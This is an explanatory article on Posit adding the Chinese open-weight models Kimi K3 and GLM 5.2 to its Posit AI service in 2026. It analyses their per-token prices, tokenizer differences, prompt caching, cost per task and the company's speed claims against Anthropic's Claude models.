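# Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 in Posit AI: cost, speed and why Western developers adopt Chinese open-weight models

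## What Posit added in August 2026, and how Posit AI works

Posit, an American company that makes data science software, sells access to large language models through a subscription service called Posit AI. On 10 August 2026 it added two Chinese models to the service: Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and GLM 5.2, from Z.ai. Until then subscribers could choose between Claude models, from the American company Anthropic, and one small model from Google. Simon Couch, a software engineer at Posit, wrote the announcement. Posit repeated the news in its monthly newsletter on 2 September, which is why some accounts date the addition to September.

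Couch wrote that both new models are "substantially cheaper than the proprietary models they feel most similar to". A proprietary model is one that customers can use only through its maker or the maker's chosen partners, as with Claude. The price comparison therefore depends on which Claude model Kimi K3 is judged to resemble. Anthropic sells Claude in tiers, which from lowest to highest are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Based on Posit's internal testing, Couch placed Kimi K3 between Opus 5 and Fable 5. Kimi K3 costs less than Opus 5 but the same per unit of text as Sonnet 5, so a user who finds it closer to Sonnet gets no discount on the listed rate. Couch likened GLM 5.2 to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5, but only for coding.

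He then conceded that the models are "a bit rougher on the edges", but the only specific shortcoming he described is that GLM 5.2 cannot process images.

Couch said the two models produce "almost twice as many tokens per second" as Anthropic's. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. He attributed this ratio, too, to internal testing and published no measurements to support it.

Posit dropped some of these qualifications when it repeated the news. In its September newsletter, it still referred to internal testing but left out the rough edges, and it changed the claim about price to one about "lower cost-per-token rates". It attributed those rates partly to more efficient tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. This is a mistake, because a more efficient tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer tokens, which lowers the total cost but not the rate per token. In its August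 2026 changelog, Posit stated the speed ratio without mentioning testing. The wording of 10 August is the most careful of the three and the fairest to judge Posit by.

In its AI newsletter of 14 August, Posit advised readers to start with the most expensive OpenAI or Anthropic model they have access to, learn what it can do, and only then try cheaper ones. Posit described Kimi K3 as the best open-weight model for data analysis and GLM 5.2 as a strong one for coding that involves no images, but did not present either as a replacement for Claude.

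### Posit and its tools

Posit began in 2009 as RStudio, according to its *About us* page, and took its present name in 2022. Its best-known product, still called RStudio, is a free, open-source program in which analysts write code, run it, and view the resulting tables and plots. It was originally built for R, a programming language for statistics, and also supports Python. Positron, the company's newer program of the same kind, supports R and Python equally and is built on the same foundation as Microsoft's editor VS Code. Posit released the first stable desktop version of Positron in August 2025.

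Most people who use Posit's tools pay nothing. Posit's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) reports more than 10,000 paying customers and millions of users of the free software, and estimates that about 35% of the company's engineering effort went into open-source work as of December 2024. Posit is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated purpose, creating free software for data science and research, alongside the interests of shareholders. *Introducing AI in RStudio* (Cheng, Rohrbaugh and Altman, 2026) describes Posit AI as one of the commercial products whose revenue funds that software. Posit AI therefore cannot run at a loss for long, which explains much of its pricing.

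Subscribers mostly use the service for Posit Assistant, a coding and data-analysis agent inside RStudio and Positron. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can carry out a series of actions instead of only replying. If a user asks why sales fell in March, for example, Posit Assistant sends the question to a model, together with information about the data and packages the user has loaded. The model returns code, which Posit Assistant runs in the user's own R or Python session. Posit Assistant then sends the output back, including any plot, and the model uses it to choose the next step. Cheng and colleagues contrasted this with the older habit of pasting code into a browser chatbot, which has no access to the data and has to guess what is in it.

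The software around the model, which handles permissions, context and running code, is called a harness. *Introducing Posit AI* (Couch, 2026) describes the basic loop of reading files, writing them and running commands as fairly easy to build. The hard engineering was in the remaining tenth of the work, which included handling approvals and interruptions and keeping a long conversation within the model's limits. The harness stays the same when a user picks another model from the menu, even mid-conversation, so adding Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 gave subscribers two more models in a tool they already knew.

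The subscription covers a second feature, Next Edit Suggestions, a kind of autocomplete that predicts the user's next change to the code. It runs on a small model that Posit hosts itself, and the August additions did not touch it. (Posit's documentation now calls the subscription Posit AI Pass.)

### Tokens, weights and the two models

Language models work on numbers, so a tokenizer first converts text into numbered tokens. The documentation for ellmer, an R package that Posit's developers publish under the tidyverse name, gives an example using the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. That tokenizer splits "When was R created?" into five tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark, and splits the single word "counterrevolutionary" into four. An average English word takes about one and a half tokens. Providers charge per million tokens, at a higher rate for the text a model produces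 than for the text it receives.

The cost of a conversation grows faster than its length because every new request includes all the earlier prompts and answers. If each exchange adds 2,000 tokens, the tenth request contains about 20,000, and the first ten requests total 110,000. Twenty requests total 420,000, nearly four times as many. An agent adds to the cost because each piece of code it runs can lead to another request, even if the user has typed only once. Providers reduce the cost with a prompt cache, which stores the computation for text the model has already processed and makes processing it again about 90% cheaper.

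A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Companies can keep them private, share them with a few users, or let anyone download them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Newspapers and companies often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reserves that term for fuller releases, since most companies that publish weights keep back the training data and training software. Z.ai, the maker of GLM 5.2, co-wrote that framework.

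For a company like Posit, the practical difference between proprietary and open-weight models is who can sell them. Anthropic decides who may offer Claude, but any firm with enough hardware can run an open-weight model and charge for it, within the terms of its licence. The programmer Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that when he tried GLM 5.2 the day after its weights appeared, nine providers were offering it through a single marketplace, almost all at the same price. Tse and colleagues note that the maker of a proprietary model can release its weights later, but nobody can undo such a release. Posit could therefore keep offering GLM 5.2 even if Z.ai stopped selling it.

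Kimi K3 is the larger and newer of the two. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). At first customers could use it only through Moonshot's own services. The weights followed on 27 July, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026), two weeks before Posit's announcement. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and can process images as well as text. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranked it behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of the other models the company had tested. Moonshot built it to handle up to a million tokens at once, but Posit set the limit at 250,000 to ensure enough capacity for everyone.

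GLM 5.2 is about a month older than Kimi K3. Z.ai, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, released it to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June 2026 and published the weights on 16 June. Willison gives its size as 753 billion parameters, a little over a quarter of Kimi K3's. It accepts only text. That might matter little in an ordinary coding tool, but much of data analysis consists of drawing plots and looking at them, so Posit warned users about the limitation in its announcement.

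GitHub offered Kimi K3 to programmers before Posit did. It added the model to Copilot, its coding assistant, on 6 August 2026, using servers run by the American company Fireworks AI.

### A reseller that does not subsidise tokens

Posit AI costs $20 a month, of which $15 becomes credit for Posit Assistant. How quickly subscribers use up that credit depends on the model and the task. Couch and Altman (2026) explained in *Posit AI is priced for the long run* that most of the other $5 pays fixed costs. The largest of these is rent for the graphics processors (GPUs) that run Next Edit Suggestions. That rent is the same whether a hundred people use the feature or ten thousand.

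Posit buys the output of the models that subscribers choose between in Posit Assistant from other companies and resells it at 10% over provider rates, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. The $15 of credit therefore buys about $13.64 worth of tokens at the providers' own prices. The August price list reflects this markup. Posit charges $3.30 per million input tokens for Kimi K3, compared with Moonshot AI's $3.00, and $1.54 for GLM 5.2, which usually costs $1.40. Couch and Altman did not mention the markup in May, when they described the $5 as the part of the fee that covers Posit's costs. Such a markup is not unusual. Zed, a code editor whose maker also resells models, also adds 10% to Google's prices, though GitHub bills Kimi K3 at the provider's list price.

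Apart from its markup, Posit charges what tokens cost. "We do not subsidize tokens with Posit AI", Couch and Altman wrote, and they admitted that in early 2026 this made it impossible to compete on price with the large model companies. They said those companies sell subscriptions at a loss to win users. They expected this practice to end, after which Posit would be level on price and could win on the quality of its tools. They cited Microsoft's move to usage-based billing for Copilot and tighter limits on OpenAI's and Anthropic's subscription plans as signs of the change.

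Posit may well be right about its competitors, but this evidence does not show that its theory is correct. The tighter limits fit the theory, though a company short of computing capacity might also impose them. In May, Posit added a chart in its AI newsletter showing what it costs to run a standard set of benchmark tests on successive models. Most new models cost more to test than the ones they replaced. But a model can cost more to test simply because it writes longer answers, and the price of a test run at public rates reveals little about whether a $20 subscription loses money. Posit also has an interest in the theory, which makes its own higher prices look temporary.

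One subscriber complained on Posit's *Beta Feedback & Discussions* forum that a few prompts had used up a month's credit, while an equally priced Claude subscription refreshed every day. Subscribers can't connect a Claude subscription to Posit Assistant, because Anthropic restricts its flat-rate plans to its own products. Other companies' services have to pay for every token.

Customers can also bypass Posit AI by connecting Posit Assistant to their own pay-as-you-go account with Anthropic, OpenAI or one of several cloud companies, or to a model running on their own computer. They keep the tool and avoid the 10%. For that 10%, Posit AI offers one bill for models from several makers, servers that Posit manages, and contracts that forbid the providers from storing what users send.

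The likely bills vary enormously. Posit's estimates, which it drew from behaviour during beta testing, run as follows:

| Use of Posit AI | Typical monthly total |
|---|---|
| Next Edit Suggestions only | $20 |
| Posit Assistant now and then, for light data tasks | often within the $20 plan |
| Posit Assistant every day, for typical data work | $20 to $100 |
| Posit Assistant every day, with large codebases or datasets | often over $100 |

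The beta began in January 2026, when Claude was the only choice in Posit Assistant, so these are probably the costs of working with Claude. Couch and Altman reported in May that $15 of credit lasted most users the whole month. A cheaper model makes little difference to those users, who have already paid for more than they use. It matters to the minority in the bottom rows of the table, who may be able to afford the service only with a cheaper model.

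### From Claude alone to open-weight models

When Posit launched the service on 5 March 2026, it presented reliance on a single supplier as a strength. RStudio users could not yet bring their own accounts, and Cheng and colleagues defended this by arguing that a managed service would guarantee everyone the frontier-grade models that data science requires. Posit's position was the same two months later, when *Posit AI is Now Available to All* (Rohrbaugh, Chisholm and Mock, 2026) announced the general release on 5 May and described Posit Assistant as running on Anthropic's frontier models. Posit's changelog lists the release under April.

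Posit first hinted at a change a week later, in its pricing post of 12 May. Couch and Altman wrote that Claude was still the only provider for Posit Assistant, but that some recent open-weight models had impressed the company and it was seriously considering using them. They had in mind something smaller and cheaper than Claude Haiku 4.5, then the least expensive model on offer, so that subscribers could get more use out of their $15.

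Posit acted on this within days. On 19 May, *Gemma 4* (Couch, 2026) introduced an open-weight model from Google that cost one tenth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and under a third as much as Haiku. The company's AI newsletter named cost as the main motive. Gemma 4 is small enough to run on a powerful laptop. Until shortly before, models of that size had been useless for agentic coding, in which the model runs code, reads the results and takes many steps by itself. Couch published the results of a test of how reliably models do this. Three small models from four months earlier all scored zero, while Gemma 4 got 90% right, within the range of the much larger proprietary models on the same chart.

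His account of using Gemma 4 was less favorable than its score. It sometimes completed a substantial coding session, but "just as often" it misunderstood what the user wanted or lost track of the conversation after a few exchanges. He recommended it for basic data analysis but not for long coding tasks. He also reported that a large majority of users stayed with Sonnet. That was in the post that introduced Gemma 4, so those users had been choosing among Claude models, and the finding doesn't measure demand for a cheaper model from another company. It also covers only users who had agreed to share their data, and Sonnet was the default.

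Posit chose Gemma 4, an American model, although Qwen 3.5, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, also scored 90% on Couch's test. Couch did not explain the choice. Posit had therefore accepted open-weight models in principle and tested a Chinese one before it added Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2.

The August models nonetheless served a different purpose from the one Couch and Altman had described in the spring. Kimi K3 costs three times as much per token as Haiku 4.5, so it is not a budget option. Posit offered it to people who would otherwise pay for Opus. GLM 5.2 is closer to the original idea because its price is near Haiku's, but Couch recommended it for the kind of agentic coding he had told users not to give to Gemma. Posit had warned in August that it would rotate its models regularly, and in September it retired Gemma 4 and added a still cheaper Chinese model, GLM 5.3 Flash.

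Posit gets Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 from Baseten, a company that runs models for its customers. Posit had run Gemma 4 itself, on GPUs rented by the hour, after it found no provider that sold tokens at an acceptable speed, quality and price. Couch said this was faster than any provider he had evaluated and cost about the same. Self-hosting is reasonable to try with a model that fits on a laptop, but for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI recommends a linked system of at least 64 accelerator chips.

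## How much cheaper the two models were

Providers quote prices per token, but a subscriber pays for whole conversations and cares about finished work. A model can be much cheaper by one of these measures and no cheaper by another. Kimi K3 cost 40% less per token than Opus 5 but ended up costing 50% more per token than Sonnet 5. On one widely used set of test tasks, however, it was cheaper than both.

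Posit published these prices in August, in dollars per million tokens and with its 10% markup included:

| Model | Cached input | New input | Cache write | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.55 | 5.50 | 6.875 | 27.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 | 3.30 | 4.125 | 16.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.33 | 3.30 | 0.00 | 16.50 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.154 | 1.54 | 0.00 | 4.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 1.375 | 5.50 |
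| Gemma 4 | 0.033 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.65 |

Cached input is text read from the prompt cache, and a cache write stores text there. Except for cache writes, every Kimi K3 rate is 60% of the Opus 5 rate, hence the 40% saving. Fable 5, which Couch also compared with Kimi K3, cost twice as much as Opus 5, at $10 for input and $50 for output according to Willison (2026). At the makers' own prices, Kimi K3 was 70% cheaper than Fable 5. But Posit's August table did not include Fable 5, so subscribers could not switch from it to Kimi K3 within the service.

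GLM 5.2 was near the bottom of the price list. Its input cost 40% more than Haiku 4.5's and its output 12% less, so Posit was right to call the two similar. But Couch had said GLM 5.2 was comparable to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5 for coding, and it cost 72% less than Opus 4.6 for input and 82% less for output. Opus 5 had the same listed rates as Opus 4.6. For cached text, Posit charged $0.154 per million tokens including its markup, while the model's maker, Z.ai, charged $0.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026).

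Competition between hosts had done little to lower Kimi K3's price by the day Moonshot AI published the weights. Willison (2026) found seven providers selling the model through the marketplace OpenRouter that day, most of them at Moonshot's own prices of $3 and $15.

The Sonnet 5 row needs a correction. Couch wrote that Kimi K3 cost the same per token as Sonnet 5, and added in a footnote that Anthropic was temporarily charging only $2 for input and $10 for output. He expected the price to rise to the usual $3 and $15 within weeks. On 10 August, the day he published his post, Anthropic made the lower price permanent and cancelled the increase planned for 1 September, so it never charged the rate he used in his comparison. With Posit's 10% added, Sonnet 5 costs $2.20 and $11, and Kimi K3 costs 50% more. A user who found Kimi K3 closer to Sonnet than to Opus was therefore using a model that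 costs more per token than Sonnet.

### The same text in different numbers of tokens

Couch argued that the real savings were larger than the difference in per-token rates, partly because the Claude 5 models' tokenizers turn the same text into about 35% more tokens than those of Kimi K3 or GLM 5.2. If so, a passage that costs $1.00 to process with Kimi K3 would cost about $1.35 with a Claude 5 model at the same rate per token.

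It is not clear that anyone measured Couch's 35% figure for Kimi K3 or GLM 5.2. Four days later, Posit's AI newsletter gave the same 35% as Anthropic's figure for its newer tokenizer compared with its older one, which involves neither Chinese model. The figure is also near the top of what Anthropic has disclosed. The company gave a range of 0 to 35% more tokens for Opus 4.7, depending on the content, and Willison quotes its documentation as saying about 30% for Sonnet 5. Couch's number holds for the Chinese models if their tokenizers are about as efficient as Claude's old one, which is plausible, but Posit published no token counts.

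The gap between Claude's own tokenizers is better documented. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville used OpenRouter's request logs to follow customers who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. OpenRouter estimates the tokens in each request at roughly one for every four characters, and also records the count that the provider bills. Because the estimation rule stays the same, a jump in the ratio of billed to estimated tokens points to the new tokenizer. Across more than a million requests, the ratio rose by 32 to 45%, with the largest increase for short prompts.

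Customers' bills went up by less. For prompts of more than 2,000 tokens, the cost of handling the same amount of text rose by 12 to 27%. For shorter prompts it fell slightly, because Opus 4.7 gave much briefer answers to them. Summerville attributes the smaller increase to the prompt cache, since most of the extra tokens in long prompts were cached and cost a tenth of the normal rate.

The cache discount alone can't explain this. If cached, new and output tokens all increase by a third, the bill also increases by a third, however large the discount. For bills to rise by only 15%, as they did for the longest prompts, customers must also have been getting a larger share of their text from the cache, or their requests must have changed in some other way. A 35% penalty is therefore a reasonable estimate if everything else stays equal, while a group of real customers paid 12 to 27% more.

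Some of Posit's own staff had already reacted to the new tokenizer. In August, many of them still used Opus 4.6 for everyday work. Posit said they found it easier to communicate with, and that it was cheaper in practice than Opus 5 despite identical list prices.

### What it costs to reread a conversation

Posit Assistant resends the conversation with every message, so after the first few exchanges, most of the model's input is text it has already processed. The cost then depends more on whether that text is still in the cache than on almost anything else on the price list.

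Anthropic charges 25% more than the normal input rate to put text into the cache, where it lasts five minutes by default. Posit made no such extra charge for Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which is why the price table shows zeros. Subscribers still paid the ordinary input rate for new text.

Couch said that Posit could not guarantee text would stay in the cache for any particular length of time, and that in practice the cache worked slightly less efficiently than with Claude. He did not give a figure.

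Rereading a 100,000-token conversation from the cache costs 3.3 cents with Kimi K3. If the provider has dropped the conversation from the cache, rereading it costs 33 cents, before any output. The same text comes to about 135,000 tokens with Claude Opus 5, and the cost rises from 7 cents to 93 because the user pays the surcharge for storing it in the cache again. A single cache miss therefore adds more to the cost with Claude. In a November guide to monitoring costs, Posit (2026) advised users to consider starting a new conversation when they return to a long one after a few hours.

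The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also monitors its prompt cache hit rate, and a team member quoted by Willison (2026) said that they design their whole harness around the cache and treat a low hit rate as an incident.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst's session involves 1 million tokens of rereading, 100,000 tokens of new input and 20,000 tokens of output, as counted by Kimi K3's tokenizer. About twenty requests would add up to roughly that much as a conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. For the Claude 5 models, all three counts are 35% higher. Haiku 4.5 uses the older Claude tokenizer, so its counts stay the same. New input for Claude is charged at the cache-write rate, and every reread is assumed to hit the cache.

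| Model | Rereading | New input | Output | Total | Sessions per $15 of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | $0.74 | $0.93 | $0.74 | $2.41 | 6 |
| Sonnet 5, as Posit listed it | $0.45 | $0.56 | $0.45 | $1.45 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.33 | $0.33 | $0.33 | $0.99 | 15 |
| Sonnet 5, at its permanent price | $0.30 | $0.37 | $0.30 | $0.97 | 16 |
| GLM 5.2 | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.10 | $0.40 | 37 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $0.11 | $0.14 | $0.11 | $0.36 | 42 |

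(Rounding leaves one row a cent out.)

Couch was right that the price list understates the saving. Kimi K3 costs 59% less than Opus 5 here, compared with 40% less per token. If both tokenizers produced the same number of tokens, instead of differing by the doubtful 35%, the Opus 5 session would cost $1.79 and Kimi K3 would still be 45% cheaper.

At the price Posit listed, Kimi K3 costs almost a third less than Sonnet 5. At the price Anthropic made permanent, the two cost practically the same, but only because Sonnet's tokenizer and the cache surcharge cancel out its lower rates. If the tokenizer raised Sonnet's cost by only 12 to 27%, the increase OpenRouter's customers saw in their bills, Kimi K3 would be 9 to 24% more expensive than Sonnet 5.

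GLM 5.2 is still clearly cheaper than the models Couch compared it with. Its session costs 58% less than Sonnet 5's at the permanent price. A session with Opus 4.6, which uses an older tokenizer, would cost $1.79, more than four times as much as with GLM 5.2.

Cache misses can change these results. Each million tokens that Kimi K3 has to process afresh costs $3.30 instead of $0.33, a difference of $2.97. Kimi K3 is about 45.8 cents cheaper than Sonnet 5 at the listed price, so it loses that advantage once about 15% of the reread text misses the cache (0.458 / 2.97), provided that Sonnet never misses. At Sonnet's permanent price, Kimi K3 is not cheaper even without cache misses. For Kimi K3 to lose its advantage over Opus 5, nearly half of the reread text would have to miss, which seems unlikely because Posit described the cache as only slightly less efficient.

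The assumption that Claude never misses also favors Claude. If both models miss equally often, the surcharge raises Sonnet 5's cost, and above a miss rate of about 6% Kimi K3 becomes slightly cheaper even at the permanent price. In practice, the two cost about the same for the same text.

The balance between reading and writing matters less for this comparison than one might expect. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, publishes a blended price that assumes seven cached tokens and two new ones for every token of output, a much larger share of output than in the example above. At the makers' own rates, the blended price per million tokens is $2.31 for Kimi K3, $3.85 for Claude Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5*) and $0.90 for GLM 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *GLM-5.2*). Kimi K3 is again 40% cheaper than Opus 5, because each of its three rates is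 40% lower. The blend doesn't account for differences between the tokenizers or the surcharge for cache writes.

### What a finished task costs

The price per token doesn't determine the cost of a job on its own, because models read and write different amounts of text to do the same job. Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for that reasoning as output. One model may need three attempts and long reasoning for a job that another finishes in a single step. Willison wrote in November that comparing prices per token no longer makes much sense for this reason, and pointed readers to the cost per task that Artificial Analysis calculates.

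Artificial Analysis runs each model through a collection of tests called the Intelligence Index and divides the bill by the number of tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the result for Kimi K3 in July, a day after its release, and Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) followed a week later with the current Claude models. The costs are at the makers' own prices:

| Model | Cost per task, July 2026 |
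|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $2.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1.53 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.94 |
| GLM 5.2 | $0.32 |

Kimi K3 cost 54% less than Opus 5, close to the saving in the worked example. It also cost 39% less than Sonnet 5, even though each of its tokens cost more. The cost given for Sonnet appears to use the $2 and $10 rates already, since it is exactly two thirds of the $2.29 that Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reported for a June test at $3 and $15.

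The June test helps explain why. Sonnet 5 had the same rates as Kimi K3, $3 and $15, but cost 2.4 times as much per task. The tokenizer and the cache surcharge account for a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of 1.6 or 1.7 must come mostly from Sonnet 5 doing more work on each task. Artificial Analysis ran it at maximum effort, the highest setting for how much reasoning a Claude model does. It found that Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6 and took about three times as many steps in tests of office work. At those rates, Sonnet 5 also cost more per task than Opus 4.8, which has a much higher price per token.

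GLM 5.2 also used a lot of tokens, producing about 43,000 output tokens per task, of which 37,000 were reasoning. Kimi K2.6, the predecessor of Kimi K3, produced 35,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large Chinese open-weight model, produced 37,000. Artificial Analysis did not publish a per-task figure for Kimi K3 in July, but it reported that the model used 132 million output tokens for the whole index, compared with 166 million for Kimi K2.6. Scaling Kimi K2.6's per-task figure by that ratio gives about 28,000 for Kimi K3.

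GLM 5.2 wrote about 50% more tokens than Kimi K3 but cost far less because its rates were lower. Its 43,000 tokens cost 19 cents at Z.ai's rate of $4.40 per million, while Kimi K3's 28,000 cost 42 cents at Moonshot's rate of $15. The exact saving is less certain than it looks in the table, because Artificial Analysis put GLM 5.2 at about $0.46 per task in June and gave no reason for the lower number in July. At either figure, GLM 5.2 cost at least 70% less than Sonnet 5.

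Kimi K3 looked less economical on a harder test, AA-Briefcase, in which Artificial Analysis gives models realistic office assignments that involve thousands of files and end in a spreadsheet, presentation or similar product. These assignments are closer to an agent's long working session than most of the index is. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 cost $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8 and about ten times as much as Kimi K2.6. It took an average of 83 turns (rounds of acting and reading the result), compared with 67 for Fable 5.

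Kimi K3 wrote 120,000 tokens of output per task, which accounted for $1.80 of that bill at Moonshot's rate. The other $8.77 paid for input, and with 83 turns, much of that input must have been the same material sent repeatedly. On work of this kind, the number of turns and caching affect the total cost more than the price of output does.

How much Kimi K3 saves on these long tasks depends on Claude's effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 cost $17.79 per task at maximum effort, $14.26 one level down and $10.41 at "high", the level below that. Kimi K3 was 41% cheaper than Opus 5 at maximum effort but slightly more expensive than Opus 5 at high effort, which also scored better. Someone who runs Opus 5 at maximum effort could therefore save as much by lowering the setting to high as by switching to Kimi K3. Kimi K3 also has a lower effort setting, which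 would presumably make it cheaper but probably reduce its quality.

None of these tests used Posit Assistant or Baseten's servers, and few of Posit's customers work through thousands of files at a time. For ordinary data analysis, the index is probably the better guide to Kimi K3's cost, and AA-Briefcase is a warning about long sessions. Posit hasn't published the cost per task on its own service, although Posit Assistant now shows users the estimated cost of each turn.

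### Prices by December 2026

The August comparison was out of date within weeks, because Anthropic replaced all three Claude models in Posit's table. Opus 5.5 cost 20% less per token than Opus 5, at $4 and $20, and Anthropic estimated that typical usage would cost 40% less (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%*, 2026). Sonnet 5.5 stayed at $2 and $10, but Anthropic estimated that it would need far fewer tokens for the same work, making a task up to 30% cheaper (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5*, 28 September 2026). The steepest cut came in October with Haiku 5.5, which costs 90% less than Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens (Rijo, *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*, 2026). At the same time, Anthropic halved the price of cached text for Sonnet 5.5 to $0.10 per million tokens.

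Moonshot AI also lowered its prices. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October, costs $2 and $10, a third less than Kimi K3.

Posit now tells subscribers how fast each model uses up their credit relative to Sonnet 5.5. At the start of December, Posit's *Available models* listed these rates, among others:

| Model | Credit used, relative to Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2x |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2x |
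| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1x |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0.8x |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.7x |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts over 100,000 tokens | 0.3x |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.1x |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.1x |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, shorter prompts | 0.06x |

Posit does not explain how it calculated these ratios, but they seem to compare the cost of handling the same text, with tokenizers and caching taken into account, rather than the cost of finishing the same task. They can't be plain price ratios, since Kimi K3's rates for new input and output are 1.5 times those of Sonnet 5.5, while Posit lists it at 1.2. At December prices, and if Sonnet 5.5 has the same tokenizer as Sonnet 5, the analyst's session in the worked example costs about $0.82 with Sonnet 5.5. With Kimi K3 it still costs $0.99, which is 1.2 times as much. The same calculation gives a ratio of 0.06 for Haiku 5.5 and, if Moonshot discounts cached text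 by the usual 90%, 0.8 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. All three ratios match Posit's list.

Willison reproduced an Artificial Analysis chart, from shortly before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, showing what it cost to run the entire index on each model. The bill was $2,503 for GLM 5.3, $3,658 for Kimi K3, $7,260 for Sonnet 5.5 and $8,708 for Opus 5.5, with the Claude models again at maximum effort. Kimi K3 cost half as much as Sonnet 5.5 on those tests, although on Posit's list it uses credit 20% faster for the same amount of text. To save a subscriber money, Kimi K3 has to do the work with at least a sixth less text than Sonnet 5.5, and on the index it did much better than that. Users can find out whether it does so in an ordinary R session, with Sonnet at a moderate setting, only by trying both.

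The August claim therefore no longer holds up well for Kimi K3, which still uses 40% less credit than the current Opus but now uses more than Posit's recommended default. The claim holds up better for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses 60% less credit than Opus 5.5. That is almost exactly the advantage Kimi K3 had over Opus 5 in the worked example, but Moonshot had to release a cheaper model within about three months to maintain it.

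GLM's relative price changed more. In August, GLM 5.2 cost about the same per token as Anthropic's cheapest model. By October, its input price of $1.40 was fourteen times that of Haiku 5.5. GLM 5.3 uses 30% less credit than Sonnet 5.5, a smaller saving than GLM 5.2 offered against Sonnet 5. According to Posit's table, GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash use the least credit only when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. For shorter prompts, the cheapest model in Posit AI is a proprietary one from Anthropic, although Posit still describes the two Flash models as the options that use the least credit.

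## What "almost twice as fast" measures

Couch's speed claim is about output speed, the number of tokens per second that a model delivers once it has started writing. The wait before that is called the time to first token. The time to finish a task depends on both, and also on how much the model writes, how many requests it makes and how long the agent's code takes to run.

Suppose Model A streams 120 tokens per second and Model B streams 60, and both start after one second. If Model A writes 6,000 tokens to solve a problem and Model B writes 2,400, Model A takes 51 seconds and Model B takes 41. Model A is twice as fast by Couch's measure but finishes ten seconds later.

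Similarly, GLM 5.2 streams faster than Kimi K3 but would take longer to write its output for each task. On the servers of Baseten, the company that runs both models for Posit, GLM 5.2 streamed 128 tokens per second in autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*. Kimi K3 streamed 96, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*. But GLM 5.2 wrote about 43,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with an estimated 28,000 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, writing would take 5.6 minutes per task for GLM 5.2 and 4.9 minutes for Kimi K3. GLM 5.2's predecessor, GLM 5.1, used 26,000 tokens per task, Willison reports, so GLM 5.2 has to stream 65% faster than GLM 5.1 to finish in the same time.

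The time to first token can matter as much as the streaming speed. Two hosting companies, Inco and LithosAI, sell especially fast versions of Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis measured 540 tokens per second from Inco and 424 from LithosAI, but Inco's service took 9.4 seconds to start and LithosAI's took 0.7. A 500-token answer, including the reasoning before it, took 14 seconds from Inco and less than 7 from LithosAI. An agent waits for a first token on every request, so twenty requests to Inco would add up to about three minutes of waiting.

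Artificial Analysis later changed its definition of output speed. *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* defines it as the number of tokens divided by the total request time, including the initial wait. Inco's 540 tokens per second would drop to about 180 for the same answer under that definition. The speeds quoted below all use the older definition, which is closer to what Couch described.

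### What Posit disclosed

Couch wrote that working with the faster models had "a qualitatively different feel". Posit did not say which Claude models it tested, how long the prompts were, what reasoning effort it used or how many runs it did.

The only Claude speed Posit has published is from May, when Couch and Altman put Haiku 4.5, then Anthropic's smallest and fastest model, at 66 tokens per second. Almost twice that would be around 120 or 130. They gave the figure to show that Haiku was far too slow for Next Edit Suggestions. An autocomplete suggestion has to appear within about 150 to 200 milliseconds, which takes more than 1,000 tokens per second, and no provider would sell them tokens at that speed.

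A conversation needs much less than 66 tokens per second. At one and a half tokens per word, that is 44 words per second, many times faster than anyone can read. Doubling the speed mostly helps with text that users wait for but don't read as it appears, such as reasoning and long blocks of code.

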